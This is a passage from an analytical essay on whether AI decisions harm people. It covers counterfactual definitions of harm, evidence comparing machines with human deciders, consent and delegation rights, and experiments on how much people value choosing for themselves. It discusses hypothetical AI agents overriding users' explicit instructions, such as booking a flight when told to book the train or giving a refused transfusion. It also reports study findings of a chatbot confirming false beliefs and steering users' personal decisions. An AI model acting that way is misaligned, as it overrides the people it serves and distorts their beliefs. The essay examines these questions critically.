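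Batman does not harm Robin by keeping the golf clubs. Robin had no reason to expect any, so the default value *d* is the value of going without, and the first condition fails. If Robin had been Batman's caddy for years and had received new clubs every season, *d* would be higher and Batman would harm him by keeping them. Beckers and colleagues treat tips in the same way. A customer who leaves no tip harms a waiter in the United States, where customers normally tip, but not a waiter in a European country where nobody expects one.

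On their scale, the traveller's train is worth 0.65 and the flight 0.70. If the default is the train, the first condition fails and the booking does no harm. A traveller who expected something better than either could set *d* at 0.8, but the second condition would still fail because it requires an available alternative better than the flight, and the train is worse.

Richens and colleagues use a default action instead of a default value. Beckers and colleagues object with the case of a doctor who follows the guidelines exactly and prescribes a drug to which the patient has a rare and terrible reaction. If following the guidelines is the default action, there is nothing to compare it with and the harm is zero, although the doctor plainly harmed the patient. A default value avoids this problem because it need not come from a default action.

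They do not say how to choose *d*, and they regard this as a strength. In one example, a system that reads brain scans is more accurate overall than human readers but misses an operable tumour, and the patient dies. The family compares the death with what a human reader would probably have found. The hospital replies that using the system is the best policy, so the only fair comparison is with other results that policy could have produced. The model clarifies this disagreement but does not settle it, and a company that wants to deny a harm can argue for a low default.

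### The car, the fence and the driver

Beckers and colleagues apply the definition to a self-driving car that detects a stationary car ahead on a motorway. The self-driving car could alert Bob, the driver, but its safety standard allows drivers ten seconds to take over, and it will hit the other car in eight. It steers into the safety fence instead, injuring Bob. Bob says that if the car had alerted him, he could have swerved into the oncoming lane and back without getting hurt.

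| What the car does | What happens to Bob | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Severe injury from hitting the stationary car | 0 |
| Steers into the fence | Milder injury | 0.5 |
| Alerts Bob, if he drives as well as he claims | No injury | 1 |

The manufacturer's model contains only the first two options. If the default is that Bob gets home unhurt, *d* is 1, and the analysis runs as follows:

1. The actual outcome is worth 0.5, which is less than 1, so the first condition holds.
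2. Bob's car never hit the stationary car. If that fact stays fixed and the car does not steer into the fence, Bob is unhurt. Steering into the fence therefore caused an outcome worth 0.5 rather than one worth 1, and the second condition holds. The car harmed Bob.
3. In reality, doing nothing would have led to the severe crash, worth 0. The third condition fails, so the car did not strictly harm him.

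The manufacturer can therefore admit that the car harmed Bob and argue that it was right to do so. Under the simple comparative account with the same two options, the car would not have harmed Bob, because 0.5 is better than 0.

The second step is the same one that gave the right answer about Batman's heart attack, though it may look illegitimate here because a car that drives straight on can't miss the one in front of it. With this step, saving someone from a worse injury can count as harming them. The distinction between harm and strict harm is meant to make that result easier to accept.

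Bob's model includes the third option, alerting him. If he is right about his driving, that would have led to an outcome worth 1, so all three conditions hold and the car strictly harmed him. The dispute is now about whether alerting him was a real option and how well he drives.

Under the model, Bob has a complaint about losing the decision only because he would have decided well. If he had taken nine seconds to react, alerting him would have led to the severe crash, and steering into the fence would not have strictly harmed him. Someone who thinks losing the choice is bad in itself would say Bob had a complaint either way, though perhaps a weak one with eight seconds left.

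### What it costs to insist on a human decision

If only worse results are harms, leaving a decision to people can do harm. In 2018, Flint, Michigan, stopped using a highly effective machine-learning tool for finding defective water pipes. Under pressure from residents, it went back to relying on human choices, which found far fewer defective pipes. Driving raises the same issue on a larger scale, because Waymo has a much better injury record than human drivers.

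Lending provides some of the best direct evidence, because a lender can randomly assign similar applications to people and machines. *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) used 140,000 randomly assigned car loan applications to compare human underwriters, who decide whether and on what terms to lend, with a fully automated process. The automated process's loans earned 10.2% more profit and had a 6.8% lower default rate. At that rate, if 100 of every 1,000 loans made by human underwriters defaulted, about 93 of every 1,000 automated loans would.

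The machine and the underwriters did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans. On riskier and more complex ones, the underwriters did much worse while the machine's performance stayed fairly steady. The gap was also wider at thresholds where underwriters' interests were likely to conflict with the lender's, which suggests that the machine's advantage did not come only from better prediction.

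The experiment is good evidence that automation made the lender better off, but it does not show the same for borrowers. The machine's loans had higher interest rates, as Jansen and colleagues note, so a borrower who would have got a loan from either the machine or a human might have paid more because the machine decided. Automation's advantage for the lender also did not last in all conditions. Khoei (2025) found that during the COVID-19 pandemic the default rates of automated car loans rose substantially relative to those of human-underwritten loans.

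The most famous comparison, now mainly of historical interest, dates from 2018, when Jon Kleinberg and colleagues simulated letting an algorithm, rather than judges in the United States, decide which defendants to release before trial. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reports that the simulation suggested crime could fall by up to 24.7%, or jailing by up to 41.9%, while racial disparities also shrank. "Crime" here mostly meant failing to appear in court. Later work reviewed in *Man and Machine* is less one-sided. One analysis of the same data found clear gains from replacing judges' decisions where they make systematic mistakes, but not from replacing all of them. Another found that a risk score already used in American courts made more mistakes than judges and was needlessly harsh.

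Judges also differ in how well they use overrides. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang's *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* found that 90% of the judges studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of those did no better than chance. The other 10% beat it on both accuracy and fairness. On the comparative account, that is a reason to let only the few judges who override well keep that power, even if others might resent the selection as unfair.

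Medicine has a similar pattern. In a comparison reported by Medical Economics (2025), experienced physicians rated 77% of an AI system's treatment recommendations optimal, against 67% of the treating doctors', and 2.8% potentially harmful, against 4.6%. They rated the AI's recommendation better in about 21% of cases and the doctor's better in 11%. If those ratings matched what happened to patients, switching to the AI would improve results on average and help about twice as many people as it hurt, but about one patient in nine would still have done better with the doctor.

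*When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (Medical Economics, 2026) reports on an essay in which Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors argue that once AI alone is consistently better than doctors, adding a doctor to correct it is likely to make care worse. They acknowledge that most of the evidence comes from simulated cases. Two of the four have financial interests in AI companies.

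Machines are not always better than people, even at routine administration. In *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity*, Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026) ran an experiment at Peru's environmental enforcement agency in which either managers or an algorithm, chosen at random, assigned cases to analysts. Replacing the managers with the algorithm cut the share of cases finished on time by 5 percentage points. Defenders of the comparative account can accept this result because they favour whoever decides better, which in Peru was the managers.

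### Huq's case for a well-calibrated machine

The legal scholar Aziz Huq draws a conclusion about rights. The European Union's data protection law gives people a right not to be subject to purely automated decisions that significantly affect them. In *A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq, 2020), he considers four ways to justify such a right:

- Human decisions might be more accurate across the population.
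- People might need a chance to take part and give their reasons.
- The state might owe them a reasoned decision about their individual case.
- Automation might have bad effects on society as a whole, for instance by concentrating power.

He concludes that none of them justifies a general right to a human decision. He thinks people would do better with an enforceable right to a well-calibrated machine decision that also respects due process, privacy and equality.

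The obvious objection is that machines make serious mistakes. Huq describes the case of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused federal housing assistance because an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The error was discovered only when one conscientious person looked into it. Huq's answer is to improve the machine, since a more accurate check would also protect people who never find a conscientious official. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* (2024) quotes his aim as "better machines rather than their substitution with humans".

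Letting individuals appeal to human reviewers can even increase the number of mistakes. *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong?*, an essay in Psyche, describes a hypothetical automated grading system whose low grades are correct. If mainly wealthy parents appeal and reviewers raise their children's grades, the overall error rate goes up. This is a good argument for checking how the whole system performs, but it does little to help someone like Taylor, who needed her own case corrected before a better system arrived.

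Huq would not use machines where there is nothing suitable to predict, such as when an employer has no good measure of job performance, or where a decision requires moral judgement. Excluding them from moral decisions was easier to defend on technical grounds in 2020, when he was writing about tools that predict outcomes from past records. Language models now produce moral arguments on request, so people who want to keep machines out of moral decisions can no longer argue that machines are unable to attempt them.

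His argument is also about governments granting benefits or using coercion, so it concerns people whose cases others decide. A welfare claimant who cannot insist on a human official might reasonably accept a very accurate machine. It doesn't follow that the traveller should accept a very accurate travel agent, because the traveller wants to make the decision personally.

### When the person refused the better result

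The hardest case for the comparative account is an override that improves the result but goes against the person's stated wish. Suppose the traveller tells the agent to book the train, but it books the flight because it calculates that the flight is worth 70 to the traveller and the train only 65. By the formula, the agent has done no harm and has benefited the traveller by 5.

A defender of this view can first question the numbers. People often know what suits them, so an instruction to book the train is evidence that the train is worth more than 65 to the traveller. It also matters whose values go into the calculation. Beckers and colleagues normally use those of the person affected, but they allow exceptions, such as using the parent's values when deciding whether refusing a child ice cream is a harm. A company that used its own values for adult customers would be treating them like the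 child. The case is harder for the defender if the traveller arrives, thinks it over and sincerely agrees that the flight was better.

The defender can say that the agent's maker wronged the traveller without harming them, much as the lodger wrongs the landlord by reading the diary. This is consistent, and may even be right about a train ticket, but it is less convincing when more is at stake. An automated system might give a blood transfusion to a patient who has refused it on religious grounds, and the patient might then live for another thirty years. Many people would say that the system did something terrible to the patient. The defender would have to call it a large benefit wrongly given, which seems a poor description.

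The philosopher Seana Shiffrin has a rival account that fits the patient's case better. As Rabenberg explains in *Harm*, she defines a harm as a condition that clashes severely with the person's will, without comparing that condition with any alternative. The transfusion can therefore be a harm even though it saved the patient's life. The traveller has a weaker case, since a seat on a plane rarely clashes severely with anyone's will.

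Defenders of the comparative account can also count lost control as part of the result. Richens and colleagues' framework permits this, because the value to a person can depend on what the agent did as well as on how things turned out. Let *c* be the cost to the traveller of having the decision taken away. The flight is then worth 70 − *c*, and

$$\text{harm} = \max\{0,\; 65 - (70 - c)\} = \max\{0,\; c - 5\}$$

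If *c* is 3, the traveller is still 2 points better off, but if *c* is 8, the booking harms them by 3 points. When the agent books the same train the traveller would have chosen, the harm is *c*, so even a perfectly predicted booking does some harm whenever *c* is above zero.

The size of this concession depends on what *c* measures. If *c* measures only annoyance, the concession is very small. *c* is zero for a traveller who doesn't mind losing the decision, and negative for one who hates making travel plans and is relieved to be spared it. On this measure, the agent can override an easygoing person's explicit instructions without doing harm, so the concession doesn't resolve the hard case.

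If *c* counts whether or not the traveller minds, the defender has accepted that losing a choice is bad in itself. Sen does something similar when he includes how an outcome came about in the description of the outcome. The defender can still say that a good enough flight makes up for the lost choice, whereas Krook thinks that no reward can make up for a loss of autonomy. But the formula does not determine how large *c* should be, so anyone who uses it must first decide what choosing is worth. De Villiers-Botha (2018), in *Harm*, argues that the comparative account only appears to be neutral about what makes a life go well, and *c* is a clear example.

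Experiments can help with that, since they show that many people give up a better expected result to keep control. The size of *c* probably also depends on what the traveller asked for. It could be large for someone who had said "book the train" and close to zero for someone who had told the agent to sort everything out and not to call.

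## The view that it depends on whether the person agreed

Suppose an AI agent responds to a disruption by booking a traveller onto a flight, without letting them choose between the plane and the train. If harm depends on agreement, a traveller who had asked the agent only to watch for delays has a complaint, because they never agreed to let it make that choice. A traveller who had told it to sort out any disruption has no complaint, even though they lost the same choice.

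### Choosing not to choose

Delegating is itself a choice, and often a sensible one. Sunstein (2014), in *Choosing Not to Choose*, points out that people have limited attention and often know that they lack information or are prone to bias. Many would rather let an institution they trust choose their health or retirement plan, and may be willing to pay for it. If a government or company makes them choose anyway, for their own good, it overrides their preference, which Sunstein calls choice-requiring paternalism. He does not raise this objection to asking people to choose if they can opt for a default instead.

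A law that made every AI agent wait for approval before spending money would be paternalistic in this sense. It would take away the option the exhausted traveller most wanted, though its supporters would probably say it protected choice. *Affording Choice*, a review in the New Rambler Review of Sunstein's later book on the subject, gives GPS as an everyday example of outsourced choice and reports his point that nobody has the mental capacity to make every choice actively.

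Sunstein thinks that whether to choose or delegate depends largely on the burden of deciding and the harm from mistakes. Suppose that finding a route would take the tired traveller 6 points of effort and the traveller's mistakes would do an average of 1 point of harm, while the agent's mistakes would do 4. The total is then 7 for choosing and 4 for delegating, so the traveller should delegate. After a night's sleep, the effort might be only 2, which lowers the total for choosing to 3, and the traveller should choose.

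These sums are the same whether or not the traveller asked for help, so they do not explain why agreement matters. Taken alone, they would also favour an agent that took over uninvited whenever its user looked tired. To rule that out, defenders of this view must also claim that the traveller has the authority to choose who makes the decision.

That authority covers only the traveller's own decisions. A supermarket chain that agrees to use scheduling software can't agree to it on behalf of its store managers. The view is least useful for the bank's loan applicant, who never agreed to the software but also could not have stopped a loan officer from making the decision.

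### When a platform blocks a person's own agent

If people may delegate their own decisions, a company that stops them from doing so may be restricting their freedom. Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, study one version of this problem, in which a website lets customers do something by hand but forbids them to have an AI agent do it for them. They define a delegation right as an account holder's right to have an automated agent use the account on their behalf, within four limits:

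- The user can withdraw the permission.
- The account stays in the user's name.
- The agent can do only what the user could already do and has authorised.
- The right covers how someone uses an account, and gives no new access to the platform's data or systems.

Zhang and Xu argue for this right on economic grounds. A user puts effort into teaching an agent their preferences, and the agent's maker puts effort into getting it to work on a particular site. If the site's owner can then block the agent, the owner can demand a share of the gains. The user and the maker will both put in less effort because they expect this, a problem economists call hold-up.

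Zhang and Xu divide gains by the Shapley value, which gives each party the average of what it adds across all the orders in which the parties could join. In an invented example, the user, the agent's maker and the platform can together gain 12, and no gain is possible without both the user and the maker. If the platform can block the agent completely, each gets 4. If the user and the maker could still gain 6 without the platform's cooperation, the platform gets 2 and the others get 5 each.

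Suppose extra effort by the user would raise both amounts by a quarter, to 15 and 7.5. The user's share rises by 1 if the platform has a veto and by 1.25 if it does not. If the effort costs 1.1, the user makes it only when the platform has no veto.

Giving users full control creates a different problem, because the agent's maker does not bear all the costs of overloaded servers, fraud or leaked data. Zhang and Xu therefore favour certification. A platform could not refuse a certified agent merely for being automated, but it could still block agents that failed the standard. They think a platform's objections are stronger in messaging than in shopping, because an agent that reads a user's messages also reads what the user's friends wrote, and the friends never agreed to that.

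This argument supports delegation only to the extent that it increases overall wealth. If a platform's veto produced more wealth, the veto would be preferable under Zhang and Xu's model, but someone who thinks people have the authority to choose who decides would still object to it.

Courts have considered the issue in a dispute between Amazon and Perplexity, whose AI agent can log into a user's Amazon account and place orders. According to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity's AI shopping tools*, Amazon sued in November 2025, and in March 2026 a federal judge temporarily barred the agent from the site under a law against computer hacking. An appeals court lifted the ban in August. According to McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, the court reasoned that the agent is a tool, so the user, not Perplexity, accesses Amazon.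 The court added that a ban "would impair consumer choice", as quoted in MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026).

The ruling covers only what counts as "access" under the hacking laws, and it leaves Amazon free to restrict agents through its terms of service. The lawsuit also continues. A judge dismissed parts of it in December but allowed Amazon's claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed, Eslinger (2026) reports in *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*.

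In September, Amazon blocked another agent, Meta's Muse, because Muse's access would breach terms that Amazon's customers had accepted. Mint's *Amazon wants shoppers to use Alexa, not Meta's Muse* adds that Amazon is promoting a shopping assistant of its own. A customer who asks Muse to shop on Amazon has therefore made conflicting agreements with Muse and Amazon. Agreement alone can't settle which should take priority. The customer probably gave Muse its instructions deliberately and may never have read Amazon's terms. But Muse works with Walmart and Best Buy, so anyone who dislikes Amazon's terms can shop elsewhere.

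### What makes an agreement count

Agreement can turn an intrusion into a service only if the person knows what they are handing over, has a real alternative and can take the decision back. Everyday uses of AI often fail at least one of these conditions.

Suppose a software update switches on a phone assistant that moves its owner's appointments when they clash, and the owner never switches it off. According to the New Rambler Review, Sunstein replies to worries about such defaults that people reject a default if it is bad enough. So if the owner notices that a dentist's appointment has been moved and still leaves the assistant on, that is some evidence of agreement. Leaving it on is hardly any evidence if the assistant quietly favours clinics that pay its maker, because the owner has no reason to look for the setting. Sunstein concedes that defaults can do real harm.

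Bundled features can leave people without a real alternative even when they know what is going on. Loi and Spielkamp (2021), in *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations*, describe a woman who joins a social network because all her friends use it. Its algorithm decides what she sees and is designed to keep her looking at the screen, although she would get more out of an afternoon outdoors with those friends. She accepts the algorithm because she can't join her friends on the network without it, which they call induced acceptance.

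Employers can induce acceptance more directly. In another of their examples, a recruiter uses software that scores CVs. Her managers strongly encourage it, give her little time per candidate and have not properly taught her its limits, so she relies on it even for jobs it does not suit. She is formally free to read every CV herself, but if she tells a rejected candidate that the score seemed like the best guide she had, her answer reflects her managers' choices at least as much as her own.

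The third example in the paper is about ignorance. A man with badly misguided ideas about his ideal partner joins a dating app and signs a consent form for an experiment without understanding it. The app matches him with the woman it rates as his worst match. She is the opposite of everything he asked for, and for the first time in his life he finds a partner. On the comparative account, the app has benefited him. Loi and Spielkamp say that he had no meaningful control, since he would have turned her down if he had known how the app picked her.

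They extend the point to government with the example of a public agency that buys software whose maker has quietly built in fairer principles than the agency asked for. The community is better off as a result, but the officials do not know the real reasons for their decisions and so cannot give them to citizens. The citizens also did not choose the software company to govern them.

A critic could object that if agreement required full understanding, nobody could delegate anything, since people rarely understand how even their doctors or lawyers reach decisions. That is a good reason to require less than full understanding. The traveller needs to know that "rebook me" could mean a flight instead of a train, and whether the agent's maker earns a commission on flights, but not how the agent ranks fares.

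People can also be formally free to take a decision back but unable to do so in practice, as when a traveller switches the agent off after it has booked. The ability to withdraw permission therefore protects people best when a decision recurs, such as what to buy for the weekly groceries. For a single irreversible act, such as sending a message or selling a house, they need a chance to stop the agent before it acts.

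### Agreements that bind a later self

Some people want to make their decisions hard to reverse. Ulysses had his sailors tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them, and he told them to ignore his orders until the ship was past. A gambler might tell an AI agent that manages their bank account to refuse all payments to betting sites after ten at night. The instruction would be useless if the gambler could cancel it at eleven.

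The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a harder case, in which a young Russian nobleman with socialist ideals will one day inherit a large estate. He signs a document that will give the land to the peasants and can be revoked only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks, and years later he does. His younger self would say that his ideals were what mattered about him, but his older self can reply that he has learned more since then and is the one who has to live without the land.

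One reasonable test is whether the person foresaw the situation when they made the arrangement. The gambler knew the craving would come and made the arrangement because of it, so the request at eleven is no reason to drop it. But suppose a traveller tells an agent never to let them fly, whatever they say at the airport, and then hears that a parent is dying abroad. The traveller had expected to be tired and tempted but had not planned for this, so the agent should follow their later wish to fly.

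The nobleman's case fits the test less neatly, because he foresaw that he might change his mind, but not necessarily why.

An agent that applied this test would have to judge whether its user's new reason was good enough, which would give it the power to overrule the user's current request. Users can avoid giving it that power by fixing the terms of release in advance, for example by requiring a day's delay or a named friend's consent, or by setting an end date. The scope of the agreement also matters. John Stuart Mill argued that nobody could validly sell themselves into slavery, because doing so would use their freedom to give up all of it. An agreement to obey an AI in everything would come much closer to that than a block on late-night betting would.

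### Personal decisions handed to a chatbot

The best evidence on what people hand over to AI in practice is *Who's in Charge?* (2026), in which Sharma, McCain and colleagues analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain were at Anthropic, which makes Claude, when they wrote the paper. The researchers call a person disempowered in a situation if the person's beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions do not fit their values. Deferring to someone counts as disempowerment only if it leads to one of these.

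To protect privacy, language models read the conversations instead of people. A small model screened out those with little relevance, such as purely technical work, and a larger one rated the rest from none to severe for three kinds of disempowerment potential:

| Potential for | How it arises | Conversations with signs that it was realised |
|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The AI confirms or encourages false beliefs | 0.048% |
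| Value judgement distortion | The user leaves moral verdicts to the AI | None detected |
| Action distortion | The user leaves value-laden decisions or actions to the AI | 0.018% |

Severe potential was rare. The most common kind, severe reality distortion potential, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. But Sharma and colleagues estimate that, at that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations daily.

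The rates were much higher in conversations about personal matters. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, as did about 5% of those on health and on society and culture. The rate was below 1% for software development, which made up roughly 40% of use.

In the most common form of action distortion potential, the AI wrote complete scripts. Some users asked what to say to a romantic interest and received the exact words, the emojis and instructions to wait three or four hours before sending. They appeared to send the messages almost unchanged and came back for the next one. Other users asked whether a partner was manipulative, and the AI said yes and told them to leave the relationship.

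Some users regretted it. In one group of about 50 cases, people had sent messages that the AI drafted or coached to partners, exes or relatives, and many then said things like "it wasn't me" or that they should have trusted their own intuition. (The summaries paraphrase what users wrote, to protect their privacy.)

Sharma and colleagues mainly measure potential because they can rarely tell from a transcript what a person values. Two people might send the same AI-written apology, one because it says what they mean and the other because they can't face thinking about it. Both conversations would have the same potential, but only the second person might have acted against their values. The measure therefore includes many people who lost nothing.

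By contrast, the researchers think their figures for realised loss are probably lower bounds, because they saw each conversation in isolation and someone who regrets a message may never return to tell the chatbot. That seems likely, but the rate is only two conversations in 10,000, so even a few false alarms by the rating model would noticeably raise it. More than 95% of the model's ratings fell within one level of a human's, but on a four-level scale, being one level off can mean rating a moderate case as severe.

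The researchers also looked for a trend in more than 500,000 conversations that users rated with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential rose, most sharply around June 2025. Users were discussing more personal topics by then, but this shift can't fully explain the increase, because the rate also rose within those topics.

New versions of Claude came out shortly before the sharpest rise, but the increase took months, so a release alone would not explain it. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude. The people leaving ratings may also have changed. For example, as models make fewer plain mistakes, fewer people will leave a thumbs down for bad code, and personal conversations will make up more of the remaining feedback. The data cannot separate these causes.

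### What a thumbs up is evidence of

For all three kinds, users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential. If harm depends on whether the person agreed, these ratings might seem to show that the chatbot did no harm.

Sharma and colleagues allow that the ratings could reflect "a robust human desire to defer". This reading deserves serious consideration because most of the users asked for verdicts and scripts, often repeatedly, and users rarely pushed back. People have long asked friends for similar help, such as writing their love letters. Someone who freezes whenever they have to write a difficult message may be in the same position as Sunstein's patient who would rather not choose a health plan. A chatbot that answered every request for a script with questions about the user's values would impose a choice on someone who had asked not to make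 it.

The other reading is that approval in the moment is poor evidence of agreement. Users rate a conversation before they know how the message was received. They still gave better ratings than average to conversations in which they had visibly adopted false beliefs, presumably because they did not know the beliefs were false. They gave ratings well below average when they had visibly acted against their values. This drop is weaker evidence than it looks, because the rating model often identified such cases by the regret users expressed, and people who have just expressed regret are unlikely to leave a thumbs up.

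Sharma and colleagues also mention two randomised trials of sustained AI use, neither of which found a discernible long-term benefit to psychological health or well-being. If people like conversations that bring them no lasting benefit, their ratings are a poor guide to what is good for them. But people can agree to things that don't benefit them, so the lack of benefit is not evidence that the users didn't agree.

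Each reading fits some of the conversations better than others. A user who asks for a script knows that the AI is writing it, so a thumbs up is decent evidence that they wanted to hand over the writing. A user who asks whether the neighbours are spying on them wants the truth, so if the AI wrongly says yes, a thumbs up can't count as agreement to be misled. Moral verdicts fall between the two. A user who asks the AI to judge their partner knows that the AI is doing the judging, but may forget that it has heard only one side.

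The ratings also matter because companies use people's preferences to train AI systems. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, which scores answers by how much people would like them, on 360 invented prompts designed to get an AI to take over users' decisions. Picking the highest-scoring answers barely changed the share that were disempowering. The model that graded the answers was unreliable, and the prompts were not typical of real use, but the result suggests that this kind of training would do little to make a chatbot check whether a user really wants to hand over a decision.

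## How much people value deciding for themselves, and why they differ over the same use of AI

The comparative account of harm can treat losing a decision as bad for a person, but it does not measure how bad. Asking people does not help much, because someone who says they want to choose their own train may only mean that they expect to choose a better one than the agent would. Economists have therefore tried to measure the control premium, which is how much people value deciding for themselves when the results are equally good either way.

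### Separating the decision from its result

In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (2013), Bartling, Fehr and Herz designed a game much like Aghion and Tirole's model of a boss and a subordinate. Whoever holds the decision right picks one of two projects and sets a level of effort, which is also the percentage chance that the project succeeds. Only the decision-maker loses points for effort. The boss starts with the decision right and can keep it or hand it to the subordinate.

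She does this indirectly, by naming the lowest effort at which she would let the subordinate decide. If he has privately chosen at least that much effort, he decides, and otherwise she does. She has no reason to misstate her minimum, because too high a figure could leave her with a decision she would rather have handed over, and too low a figure could lose her one she would rather have kept. The figure therefore marks the effort at which she is indifferent between deciding and letting him decide.

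In one of the games, the boss earns 220 points if her favourite project succeeds, 190 if the subordinate's favourite succeeds, and 100 if the project fails. An effort of *E* gives the project an *E*% chance of success and costs 0.01*E*² points. If the boss decides and sets an effort of 60, she spends 36 points and has a 60% chance of ending with 184 and a 40% chance of ending with 64, for an average of 136. If the subordinate decides and sets an effort of 40, the boss has a 40% chance of 190 and a 60% chance of 100, which also averages 136. A boss who cared only about her average earnings would therefore hand over the decision if the subordinate's effort were 40.

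Suppose she insists on at least 60. Letting him decide would then earn her 154 points on average, but she treats this as no better than deciding for herself and earning 136. The 18-point difference seems to be how much she values making the decision herself.

They might also reflect something else, such as her attitude to risk or to the subordinate's earnings. To rule this out, Bartling and colleagues turned each boss's answers into pairs of lotteries. The "control lottery" had the payoffs and odds she would have faced if she had decided herself, and the "delegation lottery" had those for handing over the decision at her stated minimum. Later in the session, they showed her all the lotteries in random order, without saying where they came from, and asked for the smallest sure payment she would accept instead of each. She had treated the two lotteries in a pair as equally good during the game,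 so she should have priced them equally unless she valued making the decision itself.

On average, the bosses priced the delegation lotteries 16.7% higher. Of the 69 bosses, 83% priced them higher on average and 16% priced them lower. The gap is 7.1% when measured by the average points each lottery would pay instead of the bosses' own valuations. The bosses were students in Zurich, but they played for real money, and participants took home about $80 each.

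Bartling and colleagues tested two other explanations for why the bosses valued deciding. The first was that people who especially hate losses cling to a decision right because they already have it, but the bosses' dislike of losses did not predict how much they valued deciding. The second was that people believe their own involvement brings luck, but 91% of the bosses would not pay anything for the right to roll the dice that settled their payments.

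The value people placed on deciding roughly doubled when the researchers doubled all the payoffs, so it grew with the stakes instead of staying fixed and becoming negligible in important decisions. It was also higher when the boss and the subordinate wanted similar things, which is surprising because people might be expected to want control most when they disagree. Bartling and colleagues suggest that people may be more comfortable making a decision that is also good for the other person. If the pattern carried over to AI, an agent that shared its user's goals would remove a practical reason to keep the decision, but the user would value deciding no less.

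### A bot in place of the subordinate

The boss in this game makes choices that affect another person's earnings as well as her own. She might enjoy that power, or she might dislike being subject to someone else's choices. Neither motive would apply in the same way to a traveller and an AI agent.

Ferreira, Hanaki and Tarroux (2020), in *On the Roots of the Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, repeated the experiment with students in France and Japan and replaced the subordinate with a computer program in some sessions. In one version of these sessions, no other person was involved. In another, the program decided on behalf of a person who received the subordinate's earnings but had no say. The table gives the average premium in points, adjusted for participant differences such as sex and field of study.

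| Who decides if the boss hands over | Who else earns points | France | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person | That person | 41 | 19 |
| A program | Nobody | 37 | 41 |
| A program | A person with no say | 42 | 31 |

The premium remained when nobody else was involved, and in Japan it was about twice as high with the program alone as with a human subordinate. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that the main motive is what they call self-reliance, a wish to carry out one's own decision, and that power and independence from other people add little.

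The program always picked the project that paid its own side more and set its effort at random, so it was hardly AI. But distrust of a crude machine does not fully explain the premium, because the boss could demand as much effort as she liked before handing over the decision. The experiment is fairly good evidence that people can mind giving up a decision even when no other person takes it over.

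### Paying to choose between equals

Bosses who kept the decision in these games also set the effort, so they may have valued doing the job as much as making the decision. In *Choosing (not) to choose*, Freundt, Herz and Kopp (2026) reduced the decision to a simple choice between two options that the person liked equally.

For each participant, they first found two lotteries that the participant valued equally. Lottery A always gave a 75% chance of 1,600 points and a 25% chance of 600. Lottery B gave a 50% chance of 600 points and a 50% chance of a larger prize. Over ten rounds, a program varied the larger prize to find the amount at which the participant had no preference between the lotteries. The participant then saw the resulting pair and said, at each of ten prices, whether they would pay to choose between the lotteries or let a stranger choose for them. Some prices were negative, meaning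 the participant would receive a bonus for choosing.

The participant considered both lotteries equally good, so the stranger could not make a bad choice. A participant who cared only about the result would not give up even one point to choose, and would accept any bonus for letting the stranger choose.

Of the 1,422 participants, 53.8% would pay to make the choice themselves, on average 14% of the lottery's expected value. Another 27.1% would pay not to choose, on average 9%, and the remaining 19.1% were indifferent. Across all participants, the average premium for choosing was 67 points, or 5%.

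Small differences in value between the lotteries, which would have given choosing some practical use, do not seem to explain the premium. Among participants who kept the choice and then had to make it, 49.3% took lottery A and 50.7% took lottery B, roughly what one would expect if they did not care which they got. The average premium was also slightly higher, at 5.6%, among the half of the sample whose earlier choices were the most consistent and whose lotteries were therefore the most closely matched.

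Ten points were worth less than a penny, so the average participant gave up less than seven pence. Freundt and colleagues repeated the experiment with higher stakes in a Swiss laboratory, where 45.5% of students would pay to choose, 31.7% were indifferent and 22.8% would pay not to choose. The median student would pay nothing either way, but the average amount students would pay to choose was still above zero.

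A further experiment replaced the stranger with a coin toss. The average premium fell from 67 points to 33, and 46.7% of the 195 participants would still pay to choose. Among the most consistent participants, the average was 15 points, too small to distinguish from zero. Some of the premium in the main experiment therefore seems to come from not wanting another person to choose.

This is hard to reconcile with the French and Japanese results, where replacing a person with a program made little difference or raised the premium. One possible reason is that people who handed a decision to the program also gave up the project and the effort, whereas someone who agrees to a coin toss knows exactly what gamble they are taking and may feel that they have chosen it. Freundt and colleagues also cannot rule out that some participants just like or dislike randomness. An AI travel agent differs from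 both the coin and the program because it picks the flight for reasons that a company has shaped.

### What the premium does to the rebooking

The train was worth 65 to the traveller and the flight 70, so the unrequested flight looked like a gain of 5, assuming that choosing had no value. Suppose that three travellers agree on those values but differ in how much they value choosing, like the three groups that Freundt and colleagues found. A train they pick themselves is worth 14% more than 65 to the traveller who likes choosing and 9% less than 65 to the one who dislikes it.

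| Traveller | Train, chosen in person | Flight, booked by the agent | Effect of the booking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values choosing | 74.1 | 70 | Loses 4.1 |
| Indifferent | 65 | 70 | Gains 5 |
| Dislikes choosing | 59.2 | 70 | Gains about 11 |

The same booking harms the first traveller and benefits the other two, even though the agent is right about the price, comfort and arrival time in every case.

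The booking harms a traveller whose premium is above 7.7% (5 divided by 65). Among participants who would pay to choose, the median payment was 136 points, or about 10% of the lottery's expected value. At least half of that group, and so at least a quarter of all participants, therefore had premiums above 7.7%. The median for the whole sample was under 1%, so at least half of all participants had premiums below 7.7%. If travellers resembled these participants, the agent would help most of its users and harm a large minority.

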